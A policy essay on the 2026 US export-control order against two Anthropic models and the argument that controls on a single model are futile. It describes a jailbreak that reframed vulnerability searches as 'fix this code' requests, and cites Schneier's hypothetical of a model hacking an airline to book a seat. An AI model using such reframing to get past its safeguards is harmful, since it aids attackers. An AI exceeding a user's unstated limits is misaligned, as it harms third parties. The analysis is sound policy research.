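# Government controls on individual AI models, and the argument that they are futile

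## What a control on a single model is, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

A model-level control is a government measure that restricts the release, sale or use of one named AI model. It differs from rules on the chips used to train models and from rules that cover every model above some level of ability. The United States imposed such a control in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.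 The department lifted the requirement 18 days later.

Officials feared that the models would help people break into computer systems. Critics replied that AI models in general are getting better at this, so holding back one of them changes little. Others think even a short delay is worthwhile, or that the order matters more for the powers the government tested than for what it stopped.

### Models, safeguards and forms of control

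A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users send requests through an app or an API (an interface by which one program calls another) and get back only answers. The developer can therefore watch what users do, turn some of them away or withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Nobody can take them back afterwards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that their spread around the world "cannot be practically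 contained". A government can order the developer of a closed model to switch it off at any time, but has to act before publication if the model is open-weight.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the ones at issue here. The company trains the model to refuse some requests and searches records of past use for patterns of misuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange as it happens and block what looks harmful. Anthropic sets these to block too much rather than too little, so they also stop many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a "safety margin".

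A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin and unlock little that is dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. Much of the June dispute was about where one jailbreak fell on this scale.

A model usually runs inside a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools, splits up tasks and guides its work, and what the model achieves depends partly on this software. Anthropic gives the example of the video game Pokémon FireRed, which earlier Claude models struggled with even when a harness gave them extra help, while Fable 5 finished it with a minimal one. If a better model needs less harness, a better harness may also make up for some of what a weaker model lacks. The substitute for a controlled model on a given task may therefore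 be a combination of models and software rather than a single rival.

A government can control a single model by blocking its release, requiring a licence to pass it on, limiting who may use it, or ordering the developer to recall it. In practice these controls overlap. The June order was formally a licence requirement, but it had the effect of a recall, and after two weeks it became a list of permitted users.

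### From release to return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was the version for the general public. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or suspected distillation (training another model on its answers to reproduce some of its abilities), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it, through an Anthropic programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic described Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities as the strongest of any model in the world.

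A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government several times that the release was coming and had heard no objection. Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment, in a story iTnews ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

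The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a way past some of its safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Axios found that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

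On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. Anthropic did not take them down. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg obtained a copy and quoted it in a story published by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic must apply for a licence before transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models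 were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models kept running.

Anthropic shut everyone out of the model, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and it faced penalties for every mistake. Checking the nationality of its own account holders would not have been enough either, because many businesses build Claude into their internal tools. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee or contractor who used such a tool could count as an unlicensed recipient of the model. Reddie allows that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since it showed every customer how disruptive the order was.

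Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by the weekend. On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Two days later the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, in a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter, Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list held more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies.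 Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could vet its users.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier. It said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had also made commitments to the government about later releases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recounts that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke those commitments. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that this restored the situation from before the order, but when the controls ended Anthropic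 was still arranging with the government to reopen access to Mythos 5 for the wider group of Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

### The legal instrument

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department regulates exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Export Administration Regulations, normally by using published lists of controlled items. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular buyers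 in China.

The procedure is quick partly because few people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries. That regulation, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)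 to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order applied to every country, including allies. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents, like citizens, do not count as foreign persons, so some press reports were not quite right to describe the order as a citizens-only rule. It covered an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, for example, but not a colleague with a green card.

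Lawyers' main doubt was whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The weights stay on American servers, and the user sees only answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that BIS has usually understood a "release" as handing over part of the technology itself, such as source code, and said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, and that industry has relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

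The Harvard Law Review essay also considers how Commerce might reply. The best argument is based on distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy part of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, then access gives away some of the technology. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. Rozenshtein raises a different theory, that a model's dangerous answers are themselves controlled "technology" because they contain information needed to build or use controlled items such as attack software. That would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not single out any kind of answer.

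Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who commented once its contents were known, told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's judgement seems the better one, for a reason that applies beyond this case. A control on the weights alone would have fit export law best, but it would have affected only the few Anthropic employees who handle them. To reach ordinary users, Commerce had to treat access as export, and that part of the order had nearly all the practical effect but the weakest legal support. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. In August a group of senators wrote to the administration that a predictable process for evaluating frontier models needs a statute (Office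 of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The executive order that the President had issued ten days before the Anthropic letter provides only for voluntary review.

### The reasons given for the order

The official reasons are few and general. In his letter Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. That repeats the legal test in the regulation, and he gave no supporting facts. Kessler told the House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether BIS had made its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI. His answer fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that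 CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

David Sacks, an adviser to the President on AI, gave a fuller explanation on social media. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown it could jailbreak Fable 5, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Unnamed officials also blamed the company's attitude. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes one who spoke of its "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have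 issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

Anthropic's account of the same finding is much milder. On 12 June it said that it had seen the technique find a small number of minor software flaws, all already known. That statement did not mention that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June, but still placed the jailbreak in the safety margin and said that weaker models on the market could do the same work. Anthropic asked an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, to read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders ask every day. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government.

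The reports of Chinese access rest on much thinner evidence. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source did not identify the group or say how it got access. Anthropic said that officials never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the *Washington Post*, describe an earlier dispute that may explain the suspicion. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, and the firm named in press accounts denies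 any ties to China. The *Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

An unnamed administration official gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened against attack, which might take a few weeks. This is the only one of the reasons in which the order is a way to gain time.

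Some observers suspected that none of these was the real motive. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Dean Ball, a former member of the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

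Each reason for the order implies a different measure of success. If the jailbreak was the problem, the order succeeded once Anthropic blocked the technique. If officials wanted to keep the model from foreign intelligence services, success depends on whether those services could get the same help elsewhere. If they wanted time to harden government systems, success depends on what the defenders did with the 18 days. When Lutnick eased and then ended the control, he cited Anthropic's safeguards and commitments, which fits the first reason best.

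### What can a control achieve if other models catch up?

An administration official told Axios that other models on the market posed no comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Any model that reached that level, the official said, would have to go through the administration first. This reasoning justifies singling out one model only while that model is ahead. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy had told Bessent he worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the dangerous capability was unique to one model or already present in others, "including open weight models", that remained in unrestricted use. They also asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

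The capability lag is the time between one model reaching a level of ability and another reaching it. The window of a control is the time from when it takes effect until the people it is meant to stop can get an equally capable substitute. If the substitute is another closed American model, Commerce can send a second letter, but no developer can switch off an open-weight model, so a letter like Lutnick's would not stop people from using it.

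## The case that controlling one model is futile

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard University and the University of Toronto, thinks any such window will be too short to matter much. He made the case in the *Guardian* while both Anthropic models were still offline, and reposted the essay on 19 June on his blog, Schneier on Security, as *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026). He blamed the general rise in AI capabilities, in which Fable 5 was one more step, rather than "any one particular model", and concluded that the government's order would not help.

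### The argument in steps

Other security experts said much the same in June, some in interviews and some in an open letter to the government. Most of them share this reasoning:

1. An order against one model binds one developer.
2. Other developers reach the same level of ability within months, and some of them publish their weights.
3. Better harnesses get similar results out of older and cheaper models, so a substitute can appear even before a rival releases a stronger model.
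4. The people the government wants to stop will therefore have the ability soon anyway, and the order achieves little or nothing.

For the second step, Schneier assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind and open-weight models less than a year behind. Tarah Wheeler, chief security officer of the consulting firm TPO Group, went further in WIRED's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, saying that Anthropic's competitors probably already had the capabilities and were holding them back while they watched how the government treated Anthropic. The same article quotes Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests new models for dangerous abilities. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April, Graham said people should prepare for such abilities to be widely available "in 6, 12, 24 months". These estimates are informed guesses, and the longest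 is at least four times the shortest.

Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, later wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that Chinese developers have sped up partly by distilling American models. According to Moussouris, losing access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inconvenienced them, but they carried on with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading public model at the time. Moussouris gave no figures, but it is plausible that an order against one company leaves a distiller with several other models to copy.

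Schneier relies heavily on the third step. He writes that after April, open-source programmers built harnesses to get Mythos-like work out of other models, which takes no data centre, and that they "largely succeeded". One of his examples is an unnamed Prague company, almost certainly the security firm AISLE, but the evidence is weaker than he suggests. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that eight out of eight cheap models recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. But Fort had first isolated the relevant code for them, and says the test does not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models also received hints about what kind of flaw to look for. AISLE has since answered part of this objection. Its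 *System Over Model* reports that small models inside a simple scanning program found the same flaw without anyone selecting the code in advance.

Schneier also makes a point that weakens his own conclusion. He thinks Fable 5 differed from earlier models less in raw problem-solving than in how little help it needed. A user could give it a hard goal and it would work out how to reach it. He says experienced developers had been getting similar results since the previous year, but Fable 5 let anyone get them. If so, an order that removes Fable 5 does hold back unskilled attackers, who can't build a harness around another model as skilled ones can. Schneier could reply that this would last only until a skilled person published a good harness, which anybody could then run.

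Schneier also makes an argument that does not depend on how fast rivals catch up. People never spell out every limit on what they ask for, and a resourceful model may satisfy a request in a way the user would have forbidden. A model asked to book a seat on a full flight might hack the airline, though Schneier knew of no such case when he wrote. Any user could cause this kind of harm without meaning to, so a rule that restricts users by nationality does not address it. This is a fair criticism of the order's narrow scope, but it does not count against the order's aim of keeping a cyber weapon from foreign intelligence services.

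### Three claims that critics run together

Calling controls on one model "futile" can mean that the model's abilities are already available elsewhere, that the controls delay their spread too briefly to matter, or that the controls make things worse. Each claim needs different evidence, and critics differ in which ones they make.

The open letter makes the first claim most directly. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook now at the security start-up Corridor, organised it and addressed it to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. SC Media counted 126 signatures a few days later, at least 26 from current or former heads of security. The letter describes Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. It says that what Amazon got from Fable 5 is also available from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models,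 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

To establish this claim, someone has to run the same tasks under the same conditions on the controlled model and the substitutes, including tasks hard enough to reveal differences between them. It also matters who can get the substitutes. A second order from Commerce could cover any model the signatories list except Kimi K2.7.

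Schneier's essay mainly makes the second claim. He says a ban "at best" delays the problem for a short while. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos "within months", according to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Stamos expects this to take about a year. Evidence for this claim has to include a measured capability lag, but the lag alone is not enough, because whether a delay is too short depends on what it is for. Three months is far too short to negotiate a treaty but may be enough to patch a web browser.

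The third claim, made by Moussouris and in the letter, is that the order took good tools from defenders while attackers carried on. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode and a signatory, was more cautious, asking in WIRED whether a restriction reduces the risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer". Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the effort to keep models from bad actors may do indirect damage by drawing money and political attention away from repairing weak computer systems. Schneier does not say in his essay that the order did harm. Supporting that claim requires comparing what defenders lost with what attackers lost.

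The three claims cannot all be true of the same ability. If an equally good substitute is already on the market, the order causes no delay, and defenders can switch to the substitute as easily as attackers can. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, made a similar complaint about the letter, saying that its statements "contradict each other". According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, the letter says that the order took "the best models away from defenders". It is hard to see how that is a serious loss if other models work just as well. Korman added that most defenders could not have used Mythos anyway, since Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing.

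Critics could make the letter consistent with either of two arguments. The first, which Nozomi Networks chief executive Edgard Capdevielle made to SC Media, is that policy binds defenders but not attackers. A hospital may need weeks to approve and test a replacement model, and may not be allowed to use a Chinese one, while a criminal can switch in an afternoon. The second is that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find nearly all of them, so a small drop in model quality hurts the defender more. Both are claims about how organisations behave, and comparing the models cannot settle them.

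Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accuses some signatories of changing their story to suit their business. In flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, Ottenheimer lists four people, including Moussouris, who put their names to both the letter and an April paper from the Cloud Security Alliance. The April paper treated Mythos as a step change that security chiefs had to prepare for immediately. Ottenheimer thinks the capability did not change in between. That is true of Mythos, but GPT-5.5 came out in the meantime, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. A model that is extraordinary in April and has close rivals by June is what we would expect if the futility argument is right. Still, Ottenheimer's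 comparison is a good reason to prefer test results to the opinions of people who sell security products.

### The comparison of models on the Amazon findings

The most specific test concerns the behaviour that set off the order. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to look for weaknesses in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code with flaws the researchers had planted. Fable 5 declined, but it wrote patches when they told it to "fix this code" instead. The researchers then turned the output into scripts that test whether a patch works, which took several manual steps. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that this is a concern because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are.

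Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models and published the results on 30 June. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and others spotted the flaws that Fable 5 had found. In the one case where Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, all eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model that had been on sale for months.

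The result is believable, although Anthropic had a strong incentive to find it because it was trying to get its products back on the market. Anthropic also chose which models to test, and its post gives no success rates or number of attempts. But the tasks were easy, mostly recognising flaws in code that the researchers had already selected. Amazon, which had the original report and could have objected, took part in the review. The open letter had also named most of the same models two weeks earlier, though some of its signatories had business interests of their own. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry rate every jailbreak partly by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models, and Amazon's finding would score close to zero on that measure.

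The evidence suggests that this jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, but it does not show that the other models were as good as Mythos 5. A task that every tested model can do does not show which model is best, and one that Haiku 4.5 can do is far below the level at which Mythos 5 was supposed to be dangerous. Anthropic has a commercial motive for calling Mythos 5 the best model at such work, but Stamos, who wanted the order lifted, largely agrees. He told Axios that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), he says that a user can give Mythos a huge body of code, such as the whole Linux kernel, let it search for hours and then have it write a working chain of exploits. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do this.

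Rival models were close behind Mythos in the spring, but Schneier overstates the case when he calls another public model "just as powerful". His evidence, as he explains in Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI's first results support him. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 an average pass rate of 71.4% on expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. GPT-5.5 finished one range in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, which is no real difference with so few attempts. But AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, itself older than Mythos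 5, then finished that range in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to finish a second range, which GPT-5.5 had failed to complete.

According to WIRED, the administration believed that people could disable Fable 5's safeguards and get the full abilities of Mythos 5. The technique in Amazon's report did not do this, and neither had any other jailbreak known at the time. But Anthropic had said on 12 June that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official worried about that would want to know which other models could match the full abilities of Mythos 5, and the comparison on Amazon's tasks cannot show this.

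### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if the critics are right about the trend, a control could still have an effect by delaying attackers. Suppose that without an order, a group of attackers would gain an ability on 1 July, and that with the order, they get the same ability from another model on 1 October. The order makes no difference from October onwards, but it delays the attackers by three months. The first three steps of the argument establish only that such a delay ends. To reach the fourth, a critic also has to argue that the delay does too little good to justify the order.

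Security professionals usually think short delays are useful. Researchers who discover a flaw commonly tell the software's maker first and keep the details private until a patch is ready, although they know that someone else may find the same flaw next week. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for this practice. The comparison is imperfect, because a single flaw gives one company one patch to write, while a control on a model gives extra time to thousands of organisations that have no shared list of tasks. But that is an argument about whether people will use the time well, and Schneier's essay arrives at the same question.

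He concedes that a delay "might be useful" if society used it to come together and decide what to do, but he doubts that it would. He sees AI as a problem for the whole species, with no world government to constrain the companies building it, and he thinks the United States is unwilling to regulate them effectively and even-handedly. He is pessimistic more because of politics than because of the speed of other developers. He might well support a control that gained six months if a working international body existed. He proposes publicly funded AI instead.

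That sets a very high bar for a useful delay, and his own essay describes a delay that was useful without meeting it. He notes that between April and June, the organisations with access to Mythos used it to find and patch many flaws in their own software. This delay did not require a world government. Anthropic created it by choosing who could use the model, and a government could in principle do the same by order. The June order served this purpose poorly because, for its first two weeks, it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders along with everyone else.

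Stamos does not think every form of control is useless either. When Hendrix asked what he would tell Lutnick, Stamos proposed written, fairly enforced safety rules on a model's ability to build complete working exploits. He expected this to "seem silly" within a year, once open-weight Chinese models had gone well past Mythos, but thought it was probably the right thing to worry about for the moment. Over the longer run, he doubts that regulating the underlying models will have much effect, because of open weights. So the organiser of the letter would accept a narrower control for a limited time, and he objects to the June order largely because it targeted the wrong ability.

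The first step of the argument is also weaker than it looks. If Wheeler is right that rivals were keeping strong models in reserve because of what had happened to Anthropic, an order to one company was holding back several. Wheeler was guessing, and the effect would be strongest on companies that Washington can punish. The unnamed official who told Axios that any model at Mythos level would have to go through the administration had a similar idea. If Commerce treated each new leading model this way, the people it wants to stop would stay some months behind as long as the leading models were closed and American. Each round would have its own drawbacks, and the policy would fail as soon as an open-weight model took the lead, but until then the steady rise in capabilities would be a reason to repeat the control.

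### What survives of the argument

A control on one closed model can delay the spread of an ability only until developers of open-weight models and harnesses catch up. The control is worth having only if someone uses that time for work that needed it. An order aimed at the ability Amazon demonstrated was futile because anyone could already download Kimi K2.7, which did the same thing, so the order could not gain any time.

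"Futile" is too strong a word for controls on Mythos 5's ability to carry out whole attacks. None of these critics has shown that an equal substitute was available in June, and they estimate that open-weight models will take between a few months and about a year to catch up. The critics can still fairly ask the government to justify the order. Officials who impose such a control should be able to name the work they want done in those months and show that it can be finished in that time, and they should let the people who have to do it keep using the model.

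## The case that a temporary control buys useful time

A control on one model can be worth having even if it is temporary. Defenders of temporary controls mostly accept the critics' forecast that other developers will catch up, and some would oppose a permanent ban. But they think that if everyone can see an ability coming, the months before it spreads should be used to prepare for it.

### Adaptation buffers

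Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, made this argument in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was mainly arguing against a stricter proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely. Toner agreed with them about the danger but thought the plan would fail because matching any given model gets cheaper over time, even though training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive.

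A policy can aim at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, or at a fixed level of ability. A government that cares about the frontier only has to watch a few huge computing clusters. One that cares about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to watch more people each year, because more of them can get a model that has it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

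Toner's alternative is to treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which we know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, for example by keeping the leading models private for a while. Researchers can lengthen it by recognising the ability earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people to make biological weapons. Toner supports limited and targeted delays, but much of the buffer exists without any government order because open-weight models trail closed ones.

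The UK's AI Security Institute takes nearly the same view of the gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calls it "preparation time" for defenders who can already use the best closed systems, and puts it at four to seven months for two recent open-weight models.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such gaps keep opening and closing. In their model, a developer spends an amount of money *i* on computing. The quality of the hardware determines how many operations the money buys, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the quality of the training methods determines how much performance *p* those operations produce:

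*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Chips and training methods keep improving, so the same money buys more performance each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test called ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

This makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets a given budget reach a higher level, which they call the performance effect. In their example, a dangerous ability reaches a leading laboratory first, then a medium-sized company and finally an individual. By then the laboratory has far better models, which defenders may be able to use against attackers who have the older ability, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models do.

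Pilz and colleagues do not expect this to work everywhere. If better models stop being more useful for a task, the followers catch up. Some fields favour the attacker. For example, even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one. Their simplest case also assumes that everyone trains their own model. If a leading developer publishes its weights, others get the ability without waiting for computing to become cheaper.

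Preparation need not involve AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from an ability once people have it. They divide it into avoiding the dangerous use, defending against it and repairing the damage. For an attack on an electricity grid, this could mean better detection of intruders, finding and patching flaws, and backup power for hospitals. Society has to identify the risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure whether it worked, and repeat. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier models in stages because this gives people more time for that cycle. They think delay should accompany adaptation, and expect delay to get harder as more developers become able to train advanced models.

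### How long the window is, and for whom

The window of a control has to be worked out separately for each ability and each actor:

window = date when an equal substitute is open to that actor − date when the control takes effect

If the actor could get the substitute before the control began, the window is zero.

The window is usually shorter than the capability lag, which starts when the leading model first reaches the ability. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the two started at almost the same time. A four-month delay would have shortened the window by four months, and attackers could have used the model in the meantime. The window also ends early if the government lifts the control before a substitute arrives. Lutnick lifted his after 18 days, so the order itself cannot have held anyone back for longer than that, however far behind the rivals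 were.

A substitute only has to match the controlled model at the task someone wants done. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that a model may be good enough to replace another at finding flaws but not at carrying out an intrusion. The control caused no delay for the tasks in Amazon's report, which Kimi K2.7 and several other models could do. It probably did delay the writing of exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026) cites a test by Anthropic on part of the Firefox browser, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. Someone with only Opus 4.6 would not have had an equal substitute for writing exploits.

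In practice, a control loses its effect gradually. SC Media UK notes that people may get some of the restricted model's benefit before any single model matches it, by running cheaper models many times in better harnesses. A single end date is still useful for planning, provided officials state which task they mean and how reliably a substitute must do it.

The same control can also delay a state, a criminal gang and a novice for very different lengths of time. A state intelligence service can try to steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary, use a foreign model or build its own, and its wait ends when any of these succeeds. A skilled gang may have to wait for a good open-weight model and a harness. A novice may have to wait even longer, until someone packages the two in an easy-to-use form.

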